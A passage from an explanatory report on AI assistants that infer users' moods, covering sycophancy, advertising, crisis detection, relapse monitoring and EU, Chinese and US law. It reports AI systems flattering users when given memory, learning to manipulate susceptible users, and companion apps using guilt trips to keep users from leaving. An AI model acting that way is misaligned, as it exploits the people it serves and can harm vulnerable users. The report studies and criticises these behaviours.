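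Memory can also make models more agreeable without any further training. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models personal dilemmas, with and without information from these conversations, and measured how often the models avoided saying that the person asking had done anything wrong. A profile summarising the student's conversations increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

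The effect was not significant in GPT 5.1, so developers may be able to avoid the problem. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the earlier conversations were synthetic, which suggests that some of the effect comes from having a long conversation rather than from knowing the person.

If Ruth asks whether she was right to send her manager an angry reply, an agreeable assistant might tell her she was. She might like that answer and rate it highly, but it could lead her to damage her position at work. Nobody would have intended to influence her, so this wouldn't be manipulation as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it. A rule that applied only to deliberate manipulation wouldn't cover this kind of harm.

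### What companies have done and what they stand to gain

In 2012, Facebook experimented with users' emotions by altering the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). People who were shown fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Facebook had not asked these users for specific consent, which caused an outcry when the study came out. The effect was tiny, and a change in people's wording doesn't prove a change in how they felt. But the experiment showed that a platform could test emotional influence on hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge.

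In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document about Facebook's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". The document also described how young people's emotions varied over the week, which is a simple model of a group's emotional dynamics. Facebook called the report misleading and said that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The document suggests that some staff thought this information would interest advertisers, but it is weaker evidence that any advertiser used it.

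According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan by August. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, published in October 2026, reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear below replies for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. If personalisation is on, past chats and memories can influence which ads a user sees. Users can turn this off, and personalised ads aren't yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Advertisers don't see conversations, and the company says ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. It also says it doesn't optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT, which would remove one motive for the guilt trips found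 in companion apps.

According to its help page, OpenAI doesn't show ads near conversations about mental health, but that rule only covers where ads appear. If Ruth discusses panic attacks on Monday and asks for a recipe on Thursday, the page doesn't specify whether Monday's conversation can influence the ad beside Thursday's.

The system could also respond to users' moods without anyone labelling them. OpenAI selects ads partly by their expected "outcomes". If these include clicks or purchases, the system might learn that some products sell well after certain kinds of conversation, such as those in which people sound discouraged. OpenAI's documents contain no evidence that this happens. An auditor would need to test whether ads vary with users' moods, because searching the system for a category called "sad" would not reveal it.

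Advertisers may already know who is vulnerable. *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) reports that advertisers can aim ads at particular people by uploading those people's contact details. A lender with a list of people in financial trouble might therefore be able to reach them without an emotional profile from OpenAI, although OpenAI says it is building safeguards against narrow targeting.

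### How much a weak detector is worth

To see what a seller might gain from detecting low moods, suppose an assistant has a million users, 10% of whom are in a low mood on a given day. A detector identifies 60% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 70% of the others (its specificity). If the two groups' risk scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.71, which is within the range Beck and Jackson found for loneliness.

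Of the 330,000 people the detector flags, only 60,000 (18%) are low users. Suppose 3% of low users accept an offer, compared with 2% of everyone else. The table compares sending the offer to everyone flagged with sending it to the same number of randomly chosen people.

| | Flagged by the detector | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Low users who receive the offer | 60,000 | 33,000 |
| Other users who receive it | 270,000 | 297,000 |
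| Sales to low users | 1,800 | 990 |
| Sales to other users | 5,400 | 5,940 |
| Total sales | 7,200 | 6,930 |

Targeting produces 270 more sales, an increase of about 4%. Even a perfect detector would raise the total only to 7,600, because low users are a small group and only slightly more likely to buy. If sending offers cost nothing, the seller could send them to all million users and make 21,000 sales without a detector.

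The effect on low users is much larger. Their purchases rise 82%, from 990 to 1,800, while other users buy less. If low users tend to regret these purchases, the detector nearly doubles their regretted purchases while hardly helping the seller. The same people could also be targeted repeatedly. If the seller sent offers every week for a year, someone who was low all year would receive about 31, compared with 17 if the seller chose people at random.

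A seller could make more sales per offer by waiting for users to say how they feel. Suppose 20,000 users write that they feel awful, and 90% of them are low. Sending them the offer would produce 580 sales, 38% more than the 420 from the same number of people chosen at random, and the seller would need only each user's current message. The detector would still produce more extra sales in total (270 compared with 160) because it reaches many more people. Forecasting would therefore mainly help a seller reach low users who haven't mentioned their feelings.

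The results depend heavily on how much a low mood affects buying. If users in a low mood accepted the offer 6% of the time instead of 3%, targeting with the same detector would increase sales by about 14%. A profile that showed which appeal would work on each person might raise the acceptance rate in this way, even if it didn't improve the forecasts. The largest persuasion study found small gains, which is a reason to doubt that the rise would be so big, but it didn't test emotional appeals to people in distress.

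Weak forecasts are therefore a good reason to doubt that an assistant could often time its offers to most users' bad afternoons, but they don't show that users are safe. A wrong guess may result only in an ignored offer, so the seller has little reason to stop using a poor detector. Some people's moods are also much more predictable than average. And an assistant can exploit a fear that a user has described, or the moment when they try to leave, without forecasting their mood.

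## Weighing the benefits of noticing how a user feels

The best argument for letting an assistant notice emotions is that some people confide only in it. Before she died by suicide, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how her parents noticed her anxiety and poor sleep in the autumn of 2024 but thought her job search explained them.

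An assistant that notices how a user feels might help them during a single conversation. It might also notice that a user has been getting worse for weeks, or show users patterns in their moods. These benefits require very different amounts of stored information.

### Recognising a crisis in the current conversation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially as its methods improved. If the suicide figure still holds for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it represents 1.8 million people a week.

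OpenAI also tested its responses on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI set the standard itself, and clinicians who rated responses on sensitive subjects agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a specialist could reasonably object to some replies that passed.

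Responding well to a user at risk is harder in longer conversations. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of test conversations with several turns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but respond less safely many messages later.

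A newer model can be safer or less safe than an older one. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions the model receives on the company's website. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request. An auditor would therefore need to repeat these tests for each new model.

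Outside testers have been more critical. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the campaign group Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which examined the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had launched for teenagers in August. ChatGPT failed to refer the teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the conversations where the testers thought it should have.

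None of these benefits requires an emotional profile. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans the active conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner appears with helpline details. It can work for someone who opened an account five minutes earlier.

Some dangers become clear only across several conversations. A user might write on Monday that they can't go on, then ask a factual question on Thursday that would look harmless without Monday's message. OpenAI's safety summaries, the temporary notes about earlier signs of serious danger, are meant for such cases. In OpenAI's tests, they improved the rate of safe responses across conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company didn't publish the starting rates, so it isn't clear how many responses remained unsafe. The gains also came from short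 notes about specific risks, which OpenAI says aren't for general personalisation, so a company can't use these results to justify keeping a permanent record of a user's moods.

### Alerting someone else

An assistant can also contact another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before any alert is sent. The company aims to finish each review within an hour. The alert mentions self-harm but doesn't include any of the conversation.

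The feature can't help people who have not set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter had never seen ChatGPT mention it. When a colleague asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first said it knew of no such feature. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to nominate anyone. Ursula Whiteside, who leads a suicide prevention charity, was more hopeful. People in her organisation's focus groups had wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

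OpenAI can alert parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested this, 450 prompts triggered just two alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Both were for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. More than a dozen newly linked accounts triggered none, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

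OpenAI disputes the result. It told NPR that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. It suspects that the system relies on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, the system would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, and an emergency alert should not depend on a long record of distress.

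### Counting the false alarms

Even a very good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week and 1,500 of them are in crisis, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for suicidal planning. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of them. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates among everyone else.

| Other users wrongly flagged | Crises caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
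|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |

In the middle row, the detector correctly classifies 99% of the users who are not in crisis, but about seven in eight of its alarms are false. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. The company has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

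If a detector had a false alarm rate of 1% a week and its errors were independent from week to week, someone who is never in crisis would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice the errors would probably cluster among certain users. A crime novelist or a nurse might set off the detector every week, while most people never did.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. An unnecessary banner takes a few seconds to read, so a company can reasonably accept seven wrong banners for every right one. A mistaken message to a parent could expose something private or start a family argument. A mistaken note that "Ruth has considered suicide" could affect her conversations for as long as the system keeps it, and she might stop being frank with the assistant. The more an action could harm someone who is not in crisis, the more evidence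 the system should have before taking it.

Human review reduces these mistakes but takes a lot of labor. At ChatGPT's size, the detector in the middle row would produce about 13.6 million alarms a week. If each took two minutes to check, the work would require more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Review also reduces privacy, because a stranger reads the conversation of a user who was probably not in danger.

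### Noticing a decline before a relapse

Detecting a gradual decline requires information from the past. One theory predicts a warning sign called critical slowing down. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* explains that a feeling such as hopelessness usually rises and soon falls again, but takes longer to return to normal near a tipping point. In the AR(1) model, this appears as an increase in φ, the person's emotional inertia.

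Suppose Ruth's valence is three points below her average. With φ at 0.3, she would on average be 0.9 points below it at the next prompt and 0.3 at the one after. With φ at 0.6, she would still be 1.8 and then 1.1 points below. Her moods would also spread out more, because the variance of an AR(1) series is:

variance of moods = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²)

If the carry-over in a user's mood from one measurement to the next (φ) rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the variance of her mood increases by 42%, even if nothing worse happens to her. Researchers therefore look for a rise in both carry-over and variance.

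The idea that slowing moods can warn of a relapse has support from one person with a history of depression, who rated their mental states several times a day for almost eight months. According to *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, this person's moods changed more slowly before a relapse. One person's record can't show how often moods slow without a relapse, or how often a relapse comes without the slowing.

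Both problems appeared in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*. A rise in spread occurred more often than a rise in carry-over but was also more often a false alarm. Some episodes began without warning, and the feelings that gave a warning differed from patient to patient. The researchers suggest that some patients' moods may have been too unstable, even between episodes, for the theory to apply.

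A simpler method looks for a sustained rise in one feeling. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants answered five prompts a day for four months, giving 21,180 observations. The researchers tracked each person's answers to "I feel restless" with an exponentially weighted moving average, a running average that gives recent answers more weight:

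new running average = λ × latest rating + (1 − λ) × old running average

The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly old ratings lose influence. An alarm goes off when the running average rises too far above the person's normal level. Suppose Ruth's daily restlessness normally averages 3, with a standard deviation of 1. With λ at 0.2, a common rule would set the alarm threshold at 4. One terrible day with a rating of 7 would raise her running average only to 3.8. If her restlessness rose to 5 and stayed there, the average would rise to 3.40, 3.72, 3.98 and then 4.18, so the alarm would go off on the fourth day.

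Smit and Snippe detected a rise in restlessness in 68.3% of the participants whose depressive symptoms returned, and in 26.3% of the comparison group. Both figures are imprecise because the study had only 41 people. They also don't show how long before the recurrence the rise was detected, which matters because changing someone's treatment and waiting for it to work can take weeks.

The same error rates would have different consequences in different groups. If half of 1,000 patients were going to relapse, the method would catch 342 of them and raise 132 false alarms, so 72% of alarms would be correct. Among 1,000 ordinary users, of whom perhaps 20 were heading for depression, it would catch 14 and raise 258 false alarms, so only 5% of alarms would be correct. The method looks much more promising for patients who choose it with their doctor than as a default feature for every user.

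Larger studies have not yet established which signals work. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* describes WARN-D, a project that will test critical slowing down alongside signals that machine-learning models find in the data. Its researchers write that it "remains to be seen" which signals predict depression. The single-patient result is a reason to do more research, but not yet to monitor the public.

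Smit and Snippe's participants gave an average of more than 500 ratings each. An assistant would instead have to infer a user's feelings from their messages, and those inferences would be less accurate than ratings and come disproportionately from bad days.

If the method worked, it would need little storage. For each feeling, the software could keep Ruth's normal average, her usual spread and her current running average. It could discard her messages and would not need a description of her fears or what upsets her. Those three numbers are still an emotional profile that a seller could misuse, but they reveal much less than a searchable record of what she wrote on her worst days.

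### Timing support to a person's state

Software can also offer help at moments when it might be most useful. Hammelrath and colleagues wanted to predict negative affect partly for this purpose. Hammelrath and colleagues describe just-in-time adaptive interventions, which adjust the timing and type of support to a person's changing state and circumstances. Each one needs a tailoring variable, such as estimated negative affect, and a decision rule for acting on it. A rule for Ruth might be:

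if estimated valence is below 4, and she has had no suggestion in the past 24 hours, offer a five-minute breathing exercise; otherwise, do nothing

The rule depends on a good estimate of how Ruth feels now, and a forecast for tomorrow would help little. Phone and smartwatch data added little in Hammelrath and colleagues' own test, so her latest message would be a better guide. The assistant would then need to remember only when it last made a suggestion.

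Hammelrath and colleagues found only a few studies that had developed or implemented such a system for negative affect. They argue that the field needs stable evidence on predictive accuracy before using these systems with patients.

Before-and-after comparisons can make useless support look effective. Suppose the rule fires when Ruth's valence is 3, her average is 6 and φ is 0.3. Her expected valence at the next prompt is 5.1 even if nobody helps her. A company that measured her mood before and after the breathing exercise would credit the exercise with a gain of 2.1 points that would have happened anyway. The software could instead decide at random whether to offer the exercise each time the rule fires, and researchers could compare her later moods when it was offered and when it wasn't.

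OpenAI's reminders to take a break are a basic form of timed support. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures for teenagers, nearly half of the teenagers who saw one paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but without a similar group who saw no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

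### Testing whether emotional conversations help

The same problem affects evidence that people feel better after talking to a chatbot. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that people who discuss emotional issues with Claude tend to become more positive during the conversation. People often start such conversations when they feel worse than usual, so some improvement is likely whatever the chatbot does.

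Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. OpenAI became interested in the subject after developing a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in 2024. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI then worked with MIT researchers, who ran the four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues.

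Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more each day were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because participants could talk for longer than the required five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to do so. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

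More encouragingly, one study found that talking to a chatbot left people happier than writing in a journal did, but that benefit came from the conversation itself. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats made no difference to emotional health. A company that wants to keep an emotional profile to improve support would need evidence from a trial comparing the same assistant with and without the profile.

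### Showing users their own patterns

Some users may want a record of their moods for their own use. Ruth, for example, might like to know whether she really feels worse on Mondays, or whether she recovers from criticism faster than she remembers. An AI system could answer these questions only if it kept a lasting record of her moods.

A mood chart can easily show patterns that aren't real. Suppose Ruth's daily mood has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the day of the week makes no difference. After eight weeks, the average for each weekday would have a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √8, or 0.53 points, and chance alone would put the lowest of the seven averages about 1.4 points below the highest. If Monday came out lowest, an assistant might tell her that Mondays are bad for her, and she might start to dread them. After a year, the gap due to chance would shrink to about 0.6 points. A chart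 should therefore show how uncertain each pattern is and leave out those that could easily be chance.

Ruth's own ratings would make a better chart than an assistant's guesses, which can change with her wording even when her feelings haven't changed, as happened with one of the employees in Hayashi and colleagues' study. Rating her day each evening takes a few seconds and also captures good days she would never have mentioned to an assistant. She could keep the ratings on her own phone, where the company can't use them to choose advertisements.

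People with a history of depression already do something similar without software when relapse prevention programmes ask them to identify their personal warning signs. *Personalized warning signals for depressive relapse* (Slofstra, Castelein and colleagues, 2021) examined 162 such signs from 66 people. Ruth might write that she stops answering her sister's calls when she is becoming depressed, and ask the assistant to point it out if she mentions doing so. The assistant would need to store only that sentence, and she could delete it at any time.

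## Checking what the law already allows and forbids

Suppose Ruth's assistant works only from what she types. Over six months it has recorded that she is usually fairly content, gets upset by criticism and recovers overnight. It uses this profile to soften its replies, to ask how she is after a bad day and to decide when to offer her a paid plan. Whether this is lawful in December 2026 depends on where she lives, whether the company has checked her age and how the profile is used.

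### How the EU AI Act treats mood inferred from text

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of moving. An assistant that reads only Ruth's words therefore doesn't meet the definition, however much it learns about her feelings.

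The definition matters most at work. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, refers only to inferring emotions. But the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, as the law firm Freshfields explains. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists AI that infers emotions from written text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover.

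According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), the guidelines treat keystrokes as biometric data but not the text they produce, even when the text is emotional. Ruth's employer would therefore break the ban if it inferred her stress from the rhythm of her typing, but not if it inferred it from what she wrote to colleagues. Her tone of voice also counts as biometric. A transcript of her speech is harder to classify, because the words come from a voice recording but the software infers the emotion from the words alone.

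This boundary has little to do with how much the data reveal, since Koch and colleagues found that people's words were more informative about their mood than their tone of voice was. One argument for the boundary is that people choose their words more deliberately than their tone, but even words that don't name a feeling can reveal a mood.

An employer planning a mood dashboard based on staff messages shouldn't treat the exclusion as certain. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator notes in *Prohibited practices*, and a court could give more weight to the ban's broader wording.

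The ban doesn't cover customers. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives the example of a call centre that may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its workers'. The ban also doesn't cover pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states, so an employer can use AI to detect that a driver is tired.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is generally lawful, but since August 2026 organisations that use it have had to inform the people concerned. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which will bring requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements were due to take effect at the same time, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices,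 the date is now 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A text-only profile therefore falls outside the workplace ban, the duty to disclose emotion recognition and the high-risk category for emotion recognition. The company must make sure Ruth knows she is dealing with an AI system, but the AI Act doesn't require it to tell her that the system models her moods.

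The profile could still become high-risk because of its purpose. If Ruth's employer used it to evaluate her performance or decide whether to promote her, the rules on AI in employment would apply from December 2027, whatever data the profile used. If the company marketed the assistant as a way to detect a relapse into depression, the software might count as a medical device.

### Bans that apply whatever the data

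The AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability don't depend on biometric data, so they do cover a profile built from text.

The manipulation ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), lawful persuasion remains permitted, but a company can violate the ban without intending the harm. This matters for systems like those Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to manipulate susceptible users without anyone planning it.

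The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of ordinary selling. If the assistant waited for Ruth's bad afternoons and pressed her into a €10 subscription, it would be manipulating her, but a regulator would struggle to call the loss significant. A loan she couldn't repay would be a much clearer case. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a year of offers timed to her bad afternoons might qualify even if no single purchase did.

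The second ban covers AI that causes significant harm by exploiting a person's vulnerability, but only if the vulnerability comes from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. A teenager is covered, and so is someone whose long-term depression amounts to a disability. A bad week like Ruth's is not covered, even though an emotional profile can detect it. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

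EU consumer law fills part of this gap. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a customer's judgment counts against a trader. The practice only has to be likely to change what the customer decides to buy, and it doesn't have to cause significant harm. A regulator who wanted to stop offers timed to users' distress might therefore find this older law easier to use than the AI Act.

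### When a stored mood becomes health data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the AI Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including a company's inferences. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the assistant's inference that Ruth is sensitive to criticism is her personal data, whether the company stores it as a sentence or as numbers.

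Building her profile also counts as profiling, which the GDPR defines as using automated processing to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or behaviour. Profiling is lawful if the company has a valid legal basis, but it may process health data only under a special exception. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is usually the user's explicit consent.

Data about mental health count as health data if they reveal something about a person's health status. A warning that Ruth's moods have slowed in a way that suggests a relapse into depression is clearly health data, while a note that an email annoyed her on Monday probably isn't. "Gets anxious before performance reviews" is somewhere in between, and the court's existing decisions don't settle whether it counts.

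Those decisions point towards a broad reading. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation, so the strict rules applied even though nobody had stated it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even when no prescription was needed and the customer might have been buying for someone else. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view of health apps in 2015, treating a conclusion about someone's health as health data whether or not it was correct. A company therefore can't avoid the strict rules by arguing that its mood detector is often wrong.

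If the profile contains no health data, the company has more options: it can ask for consent, show that it needs the data to perform its contract with Ruth, or rely on its own legitimate interests if hers don't outweigh them. Remembering her past conversations may well be part of the service she signed up for. Using the profile for advertising is harder to justify. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the court held that Facebook couldn't rely on legitimate interests to combine data from other websites and apps for personalised ads without users' consent. It also limited the contract basis to processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and Ruth's assistant doesn't need to know when she is most likely to buy in order to answer her questions.

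The GDPR also gives Ruth rights over the profile:

- She can ask for a copy of her personal data, including inferences that don't appear on the settings page. The answer must be intelligible, so a list of unexplained numbers wouldn't be enough.
- She can have inaccurate data corrected, although it may be difficult to prove that she isn't "unusually sensitive to criticism".
- If she objects to the use of her data for direct marketing, the company must stop, and this includes any profiling for that purpose.
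- If the company relies on its legitimate interests for something else, such as adjusting its tone, it must stop when she objects unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it at any time.

Italy's data protection authority has already applied the GDPR to an AI companion. In 2025 it fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data and had no effective age checks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the GDPR's rules for AI development, but the requirements described here are those of the existing text.

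### China's duty to respond to extreme emotions

China has gone further than the EU in regulating emotional relationships with AI. Its measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools that don't provide such interaction.

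The scope of China's rules was already a difficult issue when the draft came out in December 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, asked whether they would cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. Under the final text, an assistant that helps a user with spreadsheets would probably be exempt. If it started asking how the user feels after a bad day, the company would find it harder to claim the exemption.

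A company within scope must watch for certain emotional states. If it finds that a user is in extreme distress, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, by comparison, is optional.

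How much history this requires may depend on the wording. Latham & Watkins' summary refers to "extreme emotions", which a system could detect in one message. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), refers to extreme mood swings, which a system can recognise only by comparing several messages. The duty concerning dependence more clearly requires a record over time. When a company finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must conspicuously remind them that they are talking to AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind every user to watch their time.

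The same measures restrict what a company can do with its knowledge of users. It may not make psychological control or addiction a goal of the service, flatter users into emotional dependence, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests. The ban on manipulation has a lower threshold than the EU's, which requires significant harm, and it isn't limited to listed vulnerabilities. The measures also address the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

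Users can copy and delete their chat history. The company needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and it generally can't share conversation data without the user's clear agreement. But these rights cover the interaction data, and the measures don't explicitly give users a right to see what the company has inferred from that data.

Before launching a service, a company must assess its safety, including how well it identifies users in extreme states, and report the results to the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines under the measures are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health, so the power to order a company to stop the service is likely to matter more.

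### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent, but twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or intent to harm themselves, and to refer them to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

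New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, takes the opposite approach to the EU on text by explicitly including sentiment analysis of written words in its definition of emotion recognition. But according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the law covers only systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking emotional questions without prompting and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Ruth's assistant might meet all three conditions because it asks how she is. If it instead silently used the same profile to time its offers, the law might not cover it.

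California's law, SB 243, depends less on who starts the emotional conversation. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, and it exempts tools that people use only for productivity. Companies must publish their protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without personal information. According to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't limit how long a chatbot can remember someone's feelings.

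New York's second law is the most direct restriction on emotional profiles in any of these regimes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its twelve "unsafe" features include asking about the user's emotions without prompting and using information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the system acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them.

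This law will affect many adults, although news reports describe it as a law about children. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets a company offer these features only to users it has determined to be adults through an approved age check. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough. The law covers any generative AI that holds a continuing, adaptive conversation. It exempts systems that businesses use internally or for employee productivity, but other tools, such as those for customer service or research, are exempt only if they can't discuss anything beyond that purpose. If Ruth lived in New York, a general assistant could comfort her about her manager's email on Monday but couldn't use that information on Tuesday unless she had passed the age check.

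The law's breadth may cause problems. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection organisation, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's attorney general can issue rules to clarify it. California took a different approach in September 2026, when it required chatbot developers to assess their models' risks to children and submit to independent audits, and limited the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

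### Privacy and consumer protection for American adults

Adults who have passed an age check may get more protection from general consumer and privacy laws than from the companion laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

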